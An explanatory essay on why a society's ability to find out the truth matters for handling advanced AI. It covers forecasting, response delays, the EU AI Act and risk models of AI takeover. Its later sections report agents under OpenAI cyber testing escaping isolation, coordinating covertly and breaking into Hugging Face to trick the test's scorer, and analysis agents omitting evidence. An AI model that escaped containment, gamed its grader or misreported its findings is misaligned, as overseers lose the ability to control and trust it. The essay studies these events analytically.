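# Why good societal epistemics matters for navigating the AI transition

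## What societal epistemics means and how it came into the debate about AI

Societal epistemics is how well a society finds out what is true, forecasts what will happen, and agrees on the facts that bear on its decisions. Scientists, journalists, courts, intelligence agencies, forecasters and, increasingly, AI systems all contribute to it. Several researchers argue that it will strongly affect whether people notice the dangers of advanced AI and deal with them in time. A US government decision in June 2026 is an example of the kind of problem they have in mind.

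On 12 June the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic switched both off in response. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* summarises Anthropic's account, which was that officials were worried about "jailbreaks" (methods of getting round a model's safety controls) and that the weaknesses in question were minor and common to other models. The department relaxed the controls less than three weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

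To judge whether the order was right, officials needed to know how much the jailbreaks would help an attacker who already had access to other models, and how much a delay would harm legitimate users. Anthropic needed to know what the government had found in order to fix it. According to the company's statement, quoted at length in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details. Voters needed enough information to judge whether the order was a sensible precaution or the result of a grudge. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. Other agencies might have caught an error, but a Commerce official told Congress in July that the decision had not gone through interagency review and had not required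 it (S&P Global, 2026).

The order may well have been justified, but outsiders had little evidence by which to judge it. Decisions like it are becoming ordinary. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in the same month that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted.

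### What the term covers

Societal epistemics covers both decision-makers' beliefs and the processes that inform everyone else. Writers on the subject use similar but not identical definitions. Lukas Finnveden wants the people or AI systems that make important decisions to have informed and unbiased beliefs, based on as much of the available evidence as is practical (*What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, 2024). *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) instead defines "epistemic security" as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. A country with a well-briefed cabinet and a misled public might do well by Finnveden's definition and badly by Seger's.

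Part of the ability is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance and about ten of them occur, those forecasts are well calibrated. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Someone who knows only that it rains on a third of days could forecast a one-third chance of rain every morning and be well calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Calibration also can't be checked on a single event. If someone forecasts a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and it doesn't happen, that doesn't show whether the forecast was right, so trust in it has to rest on the forecaster's record on other questions and the reasoning behind the forecast.

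A society of clever people can still have poor epistemics. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, repeat the old philosophical point that nobody has the time or capacity to master every subject, so everybody depends on the testimony of others, from scientists to journalists. A minister's beliefs about an AI model mostly come through a series of other people, any of whom may have misunderstood or had a reason to slant the account. Finnveden thinks epistemics today are much worse than they could be for this sort of reason. Skilled labour and evidence are scarce, but political and self-serving incentives also distort what people believe, and more intelligence would not automatically remove those incentives.

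Seger and colleagues point out that citizens of technologically rich societies have more access to information than anyone in history, and that this abundance is itself a difficulty because it spreads attention thin and rewards whatever grabs it. People also misread true information. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger 2026) describes how, in 2019, WhatsApp rumours that the British lender Metro Bank was in trouble led customers to withdraw their money, although the bank was solvent. The rumours were believable because the bank's share price had fallen, and customers had no trusted way of finding out what the fall meant.

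Societal epistemics also differs from coordination, the ability to act together once the facts are agreed. Two AI companies might both be convinced that slowing down would be safer, yet neither slows down because each expects the other to keep going. Another report on the dangers would not change that. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, separates tools for understanding, such as AI forecasting, from tools for coordination, such as automated negotiation. But understanding and coordination overlap. Some agreements fail only because no party can tell whether the others are complying, and a system for verifying a treaty helps countries coordinate by establishing whether each is complying.

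### The AI transition and two of its dangers

The AI transition is the period in which AI goes from being a tool to doing most of the work, research and decision-making that people do now. It would bring choices with little precedent. Examples in Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) include how to manage misaligned AI systems (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend), whether to give AI systems rights, and how to divide up the resources of space.

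An AI takeover would mean AI systems gaining lasting control over the world against people's wishes. Unlike an ordinary software accident, it could not be corrected afterwards, so writers on the subject stress the importance of judging the risk correctly beforehand, while the evidence is still indirect.

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Better systems would make better researchers, which would produce the next improvement sooner. But the easy discoveries tend to come first, so further progress takes more research. In a simple model, progress keeps accelerating if each doubling of all the research done so far more than doubles the ability of the AI researchers, and slows if it less than doubles it. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* argues that the evidence suggests the feedback could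 overcome these diminishing returns. It also considers two other obstacles, the months it takes to train a new system and the cost of large experiments, and finds possible ways around both. This shows only that a runaway loop may be possible. If one happened, people would have more to understand and less time to understand it. Forethought acknowledges that beyond some speed, even the best AI tools might not let people keep up.

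### The response chain

To handle a danger, a society has to notice it, agree that it is real, decide what to do, and do it. Events in 2026 provide an example of each step.

After AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an incident involving OpenAI, outsiders had difficulty seeing what had happened and depended on the company for data. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the AI agents that helped to analyse the records repeatedly omitted evidence and expressed too much confidence, and major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

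In the Anthropic case, the government and the company both accepted that the weaknesses existed but disagreed about how serious they were. The government treated the jailbreaks as a matter of national security, while the company considered them minor. No published test was available to narrow their disagreement.

Governments can make decisions in advance by setting rules. On 2 June 2026 the Trump administration signed an executive order directing the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The order also directed them to design a framework under which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for special treatment. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but declined to make it public, according to the Center for American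 Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. People outside the government cannot point out mistakes in a secret rule, even if the rule is a good one overall.

A decision meets practical limits when people carry it out. The June order covered foreign nationals, but according to Anthropic's statement, as quoted by Willison, the company had to disable the models for all its customers to be sure of complying. As a result, Americans lost access too.

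Better noticing and agreement help less when a later link is weak. Suppose each of the four links holds with probability 0.8, provided the earlier ones have held. The whole chain then holds with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and perfect noticing and agreement would raise that to 0.64. If the last link, doing, instead holds with probability 0.1, the chain starts at about 0.05, and perfecting the first two links raises it only to 0.08. These numbers are invented, and in reality the links affect one another, since a government that is sure of a danger will probably try harder to act on it. Still, anyone who claims that better epistemics would greatly reduce AI risk is also making a claim about the later links.

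### How the idea developed

Seger and colleagues published their report in October 2020, during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and their main examples of what a society must respond to were pandemics and climate change. They ran workshops on invented but plausible crises and asked what would stop a democracy from responding in time. They found four recurring problems: adversaries and "blunderers" who interfere with decisions, attention spread too thin, insular communities that reject unwelcome information, and the growing difficulty of telling which sources are trustworthy. They warned against fixing these one at a time, because a remedy for one can make another worse.

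Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, then made the idea more general ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk). She argues that the minimum level of epistemic security a society needs to prepare for and respond to crises is rising, so a society can become less safe even if its epistemics stay the same. Her case therefore does not depend on epistemics being in a dire state or getting much worse. For AI, this is probably the most useful step in the early literature, because it makes the long dispute over whether public debate has deteriorated less important than it seems.

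Finnveden made AI central to the debate. His *Project ideas* (2024) listed things to work on in case AI with very large effects arrived within about ten years. In an August 2024 essay, he argued that most of the risk of AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", disasters that the people who caused them did not want and could have avoided by judging the situation correctly. He guessed that well-calibrated beliefs would more than halve this risk. He also argued that the early years matter especially. Bad epistemics can perpetuate itself, because people with poor methods cannot easily tell which new methods are better. People may also agree to trust an AI-based method while they still expect it to support their views, but once they learn that it contradicts them, they have a reason to oppose it.

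Forethought developed this into a programme. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argued in March 2025 that speeding up useful tools even slightly could matter a great deal if a protective ability then arrived before the dangerous one it was needed for. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes possible tools, including on-demand forecasts and software that traces where a claim came from. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, also from Forethought, considers what happens when AI does most of the work of developing these tools. Building them then becomes easy for anyone with enough computing power, and the hard part is getting people to trust the right ones.

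The boldest claim in these essays is that AI could make a society's epistemics much better or much worse than any in history, because each improvement or decline makes the next one easier. Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution as an example of improvement and insular cults as an example of decline. It concedes that self-correcting forces exist, such as the effort needed to sustain a deception, but AI might weaken those forces by reducing that effort. The argument is plausible, but it rests on analogies and imagined scenarios, and nobody has measured how strong the feedback is.

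Seger has continued this work in Britain with *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026), a report for the think tank Demos on societies' ability to handle crises amid realistic fakes and declining trust. It drew on workshops in September 2025, where thirty experts worked through four imagined crises, including a bank run that hostile states had stoked with disinformation. The subject has also reached more AI researchers. Marchal and her co-authors work at Google, and *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) surveys how AI may damage a society's capacity to form accurate beliefs. The circle is still fairly small. Seger co-wrote that survey, and Finnveden gave input on Forethought's design sketches, so agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

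### Four disputes

The argument depends largely on Finnveden's claim about errors. If most of the ways a catastrophe could happen involve people misjudging the danger, better judgement would remove most of the risk. It would remove much less if most of them involve people who see the danger and accept it, or events that no one could have foreseen. Accurate beliefs also help only if people form them before they make the decision.

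Other critics agree that ignorance is dangerous but doubt that knowledge is enough. Rival companies and states may understand the risk and race anyway. Even Forethought expects deep disagreements about values to persist in its "more sensible world", and says the challenges might still be insurmountable there. Knowledge throughout society may also be unnecessary if technical safeguards or a few competent institutions could handle the danger while most people remained confused.

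Forethought distinguishes raising the floor, which means improving everyone's epistemics, from raising the ceiling, which means improving those of the clearest thinkers. It leaves open which of these good outcomes require. The June order could be used to argue for either. Better-informed officials might never have sent the letter, or might have sent it with better reasons, and a better-informed public could have held them to account for it.

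The last dispute is over whether more of this ability could do harm. Finnveden and Forethought want much of the improvement to come from AI tools. But Forethought worries that people might come to rely on tools that mislead them in ways they cannot detect, or that whoever has the best tools could use them to gain money and political power and stay ahead. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt have a similar worry about the related technology of coordination, which small cliques could use to take and keep power at everyone else's expense.

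## The argument that AI catastrophes would mostly be mistakes

Finnveden's claim that most of the risk of AI takeover comes from unforced errors takes up only a few lines of his 2024 essay for Forethought. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Almost nobody with the power to bring about human extinction or an AI takeover wants either of them.
2. Many of these people underestimate the risk.
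3. If they judged it correctly, they would act differently.
4. By acting differently, they could avert the catastrophe.

Finnveden's guess that well-calibrated beliefs would more than halve the risk of takeover is a personal judgement. He did not derive it from data or a model, and nobody could test it by experiment. It also describes how much safer he would feel in a world where people judge the risk well, and such a world probably differs from ours in other ways. For example, its governments may be more competent in general. If so, a project that improved only beliefs about AI would achieve less than his figure suggests.

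History offers some support for the idea that people seldom want the disasters they cause. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the examples of institutions that ignored climate scientists for decades and wars that all parties later regretted. 80,000 Hours guesses that malicious actors are uncommon, and that most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand the situation, don't foresee the consequences, or fail to find a solution that is less harmful for everyone. But people can fail to find a less harmful solution without being mistaken about the facts. 80,000 Hours cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often go to war because they have difficulty sharing information or making reliable commitments. A leader may know exactly how much harm a war will do and still have no reason to trust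 the other side's promises. The history is therefore better evidence that people didn't want these disasters than that accurate beliefs would have prevented them.

The claim that powerful people underestimate the risk assumes that the risk is substantial. Anyone who puts the chance of takeover at 1% will think an unworried minister is well calibrated.

### How much of the risk better judgement could remove

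Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Let *f* be the share of it that exists only because the people making the decisions misjudge it, so that they are running a risk they would never have chosen. Let *r* be the share of those cases in which they would and could avert the catastrophe once they judged it correctly. Then:

remaining risk = 10% × (1 − *f* × *r*)

If *f* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.7, their product is 0.56 and the remaining risk is 4.4%. That would fit Finnveden's estimate, which requires *f* × *r* to be greater than 0.5. Other values give quite different answers:

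| | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0.6 | 9.4% | 8.2% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| *f* = 0.8 | 9.2% | 7.6% | 6.0% | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| *f* = 0.9 | 9.1% | 7.3% | 5.5% | 3.7% | 1.9% |

The two quantities have the same effect in the formula, but the dispute is largely about *r*. Most critics of the argument accept that few leaders want a takeover, so they can grant a fairly high *f*. They doubt that leaders who understood the danger would act, or that acting would work. Someone who expects rivals to race despite knowing the risk might put *r* at 0.1, and then the risk is still 9.1% even if *f* is 0.9. If *r* is 0.5 or lower, the risk falls by at most half, whatever the value of *f*. *r* is easy to overestimate because it combines two uncertain steps. If leaders would act in 80% of cases and succeed in 80% of those, *r* is only 0.64.

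The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expects a high *r*, estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) that the risk of takeover is 7% if strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work, and 75% if hardly anyone makes an effort. Moving from the second case to the first would remove about nine-tenths of the risk. These too are one person's estimates, and they compare levels of political will, which depends on more than accurate beliefs. Greenblatt also recommends working mainly on the less ambitious plans, in which a leading company uses a lead of a few months for safety work, or a small team inside a company does what it can with little support.

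*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes what the ambitious version might look like. In it, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The group offers this as a recommendation, not a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, explains the reason for the delay in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks researchers could probably solve alignment (preventing misaligned AI) with enough time, but that they won't have it on the current path. If he is right, *r* falls with every year leaders take to reach the correct judgement.

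The formula assumes that better epistemics would correct every misjudgement. If they corrected only half, the 4.4% in the example would become 7.2%. The formula also assumes that correcting a belief never adds to the risk, but some people overestimate the danger and would become less cautious if they learned the truth. Others underestimate how much advanced AI could benefit them, and correcting that belief might make them keener to build it.

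### People who accept the risk knowingly

*Epistemics and coordination*, an essay on using AI to improve both, says it is "pretty true", but not entirely true, that the current race is one huge misunderstanding. It points to people who would take advanced AI sooner for a better chance of living forever, or of keeping their families alive, even at the risk of destroying everyone. These people already know about the danger, so telling them about it won't change their minds.

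Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who spent years warning about extinction risks, works out the case for taking such a gamble in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). If launching superintelligence now has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, expected remaining life after a launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years whenever *x* is below about 97%.

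The 97% is the break-even risk in a choice between launching now and never launching. It depends heavily on the medical gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The calculation also counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom says he leaves future generations to other work, and anyone who gives weight to people who would never be born will accept much less risk.

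When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research continues, the results become less extreme. Launching at once is usually best in his model if the initial risk is low. If the risk is higher, waiting is better, typically for less than ten years. The best wait is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting does little to reduce the risk while people go on dying of other causes. Giving less weight to life-years in the distant future lengthens the best wait.

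So even people who share Bostrom's assumptions need accurate beliefs, because the right delay depends on how large the risk is and how quickly it is falling. If they underestimated the risk, they might launch years too early by their own standards, which would be an unforced error. But correcting the error would only bring the risk down to a level they were willing to accept. For example, people who will accept a 3% risk might believe they face 1% when they actually face 10%. Once they learn the truth, they will wait until the risk has fallen to 3%. People who will accept a 20% risk would launch even if they knew the risk was 10%.

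How much risk people would accept therefore matters a lot. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* tentatively finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than that. Finnveden is fairly optimistic that racing states would find a way to stop if everyone involved put the chance of AI takeover at 20% or more. It is less clear what they would do if everyone correctly believed the chance was 5%.

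Some of this disagreement would remain however much evidence people shared. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances, and writes that Bostrom's paper shocked people who knew him as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Both men have studied the same dangers for years, and they seem to differ less over the facts than over whose interests count and what risks anyone may impose on others. Academics even discuss in print whether extinction would be bad, as Torres (2025) does in a bioethics journal article, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*.

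People who knowingly gamble might be rare and still matter. A few of them would make little difference if a launch needed wide agreement. But if any one of ten developers could launch alone, and each independently had a 5% chance of being willing to take an intolerable gamble, the chance that at least one was willing would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Finnveden strongly suspects that the majority could prevent such exceptions from causing extinction, but to do so the majority would need the power to enforce its wishes as well as good judgement. Bargaining might help in some cases, and one commenter on *Epistemics and coordination* suggests paying older people to compensate them for waiting. The essay itself expresses doubt about how far anyone can bargain with a person whose parents are getting older and sicker.

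These cases weaken the argument without defeating it. If a quarter of the risk that looked like error turned out to be deliberate, *f* would drop from 0.8 to 0.6. With *r* at 0.7, the remaining risk would then rise from 4.4% to 5.8%.

### Where the response chain is weakest

The response chain also shows what *r* involves. People correct their beliefs by noticing and agreeing, then make themselves safer by deciding how to act on those beliefs and doing it. If each of the four links holds with probability 0.8, the whole chain holds with probability 0.41. If that chain is people's only protection from the errors in the 10% example, with *f* at 0.8, the risk falls to 6.7%.

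If the last link is 0.1, raising the other three to 1 only brings the whole chain to 0.1, and the risk is still 9.2%. Raising a link from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the whole chain by 1.25, while raising one from 0.1 to 0.8 multiplies it by 8. Anyone who thinks governments would fail to carry out a decision to slow down AI should probably work on that problem before trying to improve forecasts.

This calculation treats the links as independent. If certainty about the danger raised the last link from 0.1 to 0.4, perfecting the other three would bring the whole chain to 0.4. The arithmetic can't establish whether people who are certain of the danger act that much more effectively.

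### Douglas's threshold

In *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* (2025), Raymond Douglas considers epistemics together with coordination and "institutional steering", roughly the ability to keep governments and other institutions working towards the aims people set for them. Like Finnveden, he starts from the premise that almost nobody wants the world to end. He reasons that if people end it anyway, it will be because they weren't good enough at these three things. He then claims that a society that is good enough at them can largely eliminate the risk of man-made extinction, possibly for ever, though the threshold may be high. He suggests that reaching it might deserve even higher priority than technical alignment work, because such a society could put off the alignment problem for as long as it needed to.

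A society good enough at everything relevant would, almost by definition, not destroy itself by accident. Douglas's claim is stronger because it implies that some particular level of ability is good enough and that people could reach it. One commenter doubted that any such end point exists and called improving these abilities an "infinite endeavor". The commenter thought people might reach a position from which they could expect things to go well for a very long time, but only if they kept developing their methods. Douglas agreed and restated the goal as a tipping point, after which a society can keep solving new problems as they come up.

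The change matters over long periods. With a constant 5% risk of extinction per century, a society has about a 60% chance of surviving ten centuries and about an 8% chance of surviving fifty. If growing abilities instead halve the risk every century, starting from 5%, its chance of surviving indefinitely is about 90%. Under the revised claim, then, a society stays safe only as long as its abilities grow faster than the dangers do.

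Douglas thinks the tipping point may not require much better AI. Claude 4, a model from 2025, might already be good enough for any use that depends on everyone having their own model. The uses that may need stronger systems, such as international coordination and the oversight of AI companies, involve far fewer people. He concedes that the plan fails if AI progress is very fast.

Another commenter argued that someone in 1980 who heard descriptions of both the internet and Claude 4 would have expected the internet to do more for coordination and sensible decisions, yet in practice the internet did not do very well. Douglas expects current models, by default, to make things both better and worse. He finds some hope in the fact that the average head of a leading AI company is at least somewhat worried about causing extinction.

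The vague threshold is a more serious problem. A commenter listed causes of catastrophe that Douglas's account omits: people might not understand something important in time, think carelessly, be slow to listen to whoever understood best, or be confused about ethics. Douglas admitted that calling all of this "epistemics" felt like a big stretch. If every human failing counts as poor epistemics, nobody can refute the claim that catastrophes come from poor epistemics, or use it to decide what to improve. Finnveden's version is more useful because it concerns only beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is.

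### How good and bad reasoning reinforce themselves

Douglas's tipping point assumes that progress in reasoning builds on itself. This is part of a wider argument about path dependence, which holds that where a society ends up depends on its initial direction, because good reasoning helps people recognise better methods and bad reasoning keeps people from seeing them. Finnveden thinks people often choose to learn the truth when the choice is clear enough. When it is unclear, they make honest mistakes, and they can more easily believe what suits them while still seeing themselves as truth-seekers.

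Cults show how bad reasoning can sustain itself. Forethought notes that cults often require members to move into communal housing and cut off relatives who question the group. Scientology presents psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy, so criticism that should weaken the belief strengthens it.

AI could add new feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. Early systems also shape what users expect, and therefore which AI products companies can sell. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in*, which its author labels speculative fiction, raises the possibility that AI could help people preserve false beliefs indefinitely.

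However, feedback can amplify a change without making it grow indefinitely. Suppose each improvement leads to a further one *b* times as large. If *b* is less than 1, an initial improvement of size 1 eventually adds up to 1/(1 − *b*), which is 2 when *b* is 0.5 and 10 when *b* is 0.9. If *b* is 1 or more, the process continues until something else stops it. The same holds for decline. Since nobody has measured *b*, historical examples can't show that a small push today would decide where society ends up.

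Several forces hold the process back. Deception takes effort to sustain, and worse distortion tends to provoke more opposition. Good standards also take attention to maintain, and people have less reason to give it when things are going well. Epistemics can get only so good, because some things are too complex or uncertain for anyone to predict, and only so bad, because people are not infinitely suggestible and can often check what they hear against events or foreign sources. Motivation also limits improvement. A reader of Forethought's essay describes good epistemics as roughly the product of people trying to understand and being able to. If so, better tools will do little for people who feel threatened and care more about loyalty to their group than about accuracy.

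People and institutions also adapt, for example by finding new ways to assess claims after they lose trust in the old ones. But Forethought points out that they adapt at human speed, while AI may change what they see and hear much faster. Forethought suspects that this favours decline over improvement. Employees could drift into closed bubbles of AI-filtered information before their employers or regulators responded. If software flagged manipulative language, politicians might adapt by using subtler language, but the software would still have done some good.

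## How long warnings take to produce action, and how fast AI moves

A government can judge a danger correctly and still act too late. Delay does the most harm when the danger grows quickly, which is why one week's delay in March 2020 led to thousands more deaths in the UK, according to modelling cited by its Covid inquiry.

The total delay, *D*, is the time people spend on all four steps of the response chain: noticing, agreeing, deciding and doing. If the hazard doubles every *T* months, a delay of *D* months multiplies it by

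2^(*D*/*T*)

Suppose the hazard doubles every six months. If people take three months to notice and agree and nine months to decide and act, the hazard quadruples in that time. Saving a month at any stage reduces this growth by the same amount, though better epistemics would save time mainly in noticing and agreeing. The formula implies that slowing AI down can substitute for speeding institutions up, since doubling *T*, the hazard's doubling time, has the same effect as halving *D*, the total delay.

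The hazard here has to be a quantity that can keep growing, such as the expected damage from attacks, rather than a probability, which can't exceed 100%. Defences may also improve in the meantime. If the hazard doubles every six months and defences double every twelve, then over 18 months the hazard grows by a factor of 8, but only by a factor of 2.8 relative to defences.

### What a three-month doubling time would mean

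*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments, using eight AI research problems. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, and the best human attempt on each problem became the baseline. A model scores 2 if it matches the baseline with half the computing time. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

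If a law took 18 months to pass and the three-month pace held, efficiency would double six times, increasing by a factor of 64. This estimate is rough because the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, which gives a factor between about 12 and 1,500. The fast trend was also less than a year old when Jaffe and Sherburn published, so six doublings would take it well beyond anything they observed.

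In the same experiment, recent models reached an expert's result much sooner than their predecessors did, but the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, improved far more slowly. Performance by that measure doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, it would multiply by about 2.4 in 18 months.

The problems were also easier than much real research. Each ran on a single graphics processor and could be scored quickly and clearly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, though four problems were too few to be sure of the drop. Neither the models' official solutions nor the experts' contained any component new to the research literature.

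*TasteVal* leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, and other tests suggest that models are weaker at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

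None of these tests measures danger. A model that chooses experiments 64 times as efficiently is not 64 times as dangerous, and people could use it for safety research. If danger grew only with the square root of efficiency, the model would be 8 times as dangerous. The figure of 64 is best read as a sign that a technology may change a great deal before a law written for it takes effect.

### How long the EU took to write a law

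The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in April 2021. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, applied from August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The deal took about 32 months, formal adoption another 8, and the phase-in 24 more. On Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, models became about 85 times as efficient between June 2023 and the release of Opus 5.5, and the EU spent most of that time finishing the law and phasing it in.

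Some of the delay was useful. The Commission's original draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, as such models became prominent and ChatGPT came out. If the EU had finished the law in early 2022, it would have largely failed to cover the companies the EU is now questioning. Governments can move much faster, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, but in that case outsiders had no chance to point out mistakes beforehand.

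### How long the Hugging Face incident took to produce action

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long the earlier steps can take. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

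The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, Forlini, Stanciuc and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | By this date agents have reached the internet; around the same time an OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected system offline |
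| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet by another route and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, traces the break-in to its own agents and says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |
| 30 September | California's attorney general serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
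| October | The European Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic for information |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| 6 December | The Commission is still assessing the companies' replies |

Someone at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack began. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. Before resuming testing, the company fixed the weaknesses it had found, but the agents then found another. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Warnings look clearer afterwards, and a company that stopped testing at every alert would learn little about its models. Still, better detection alone would not have solved this problem, because OpenAI also needed someone to connect the signs and tell the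 people in charge.

OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. Companies can probably shorten this part of the delay. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says it has improved its systems so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes.

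Outsiders took longer to learn what had happened. Three days after OpenAI took responsibility, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company planned to publish more but had given no date. The full reports came out more than a month later. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July. METR has since suggested that investigators could begin with a narrower inquiry to give the public the basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That would help with simple questions, such as which systems the agents reached, but working out why the agents behaved as they did takes much more access and time.

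Four months after the attack, OpenAI and California still disagreed about how open the company had been. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. It also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has been transparent and has engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

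California was able to sue within four months of OpenAI's disclosure because it relied on existing laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. But a court would still have to order any changes. The EU also had a law in place, and the Commission may open formal cases in December or January. Officials first have to establish whether the law applies, since it exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. By early December, five months after the attack, neither government had forced OpenAI to change anything. At the three-month pace, models would have become about three times as efficient at choosing experiments in that time.

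OpenAI itself began containing the problem on 20 July and later announced stronger monitoring and isolation. The people who control a system can often fix it long before a regulator can make them. Outsiders then have to trust that the fix is adequate, and this dispute is partly about whether OpenAI's safety statements deserve that trust.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The British scholar David Collingridge described a general version of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission that in the early 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from unsurfaced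 roads, and so could hardly have written good rules for motorways and suburbs. Collingridge thought people should stop relying on foresight and prefer choices they could easily reverse once they discovered a mistake.

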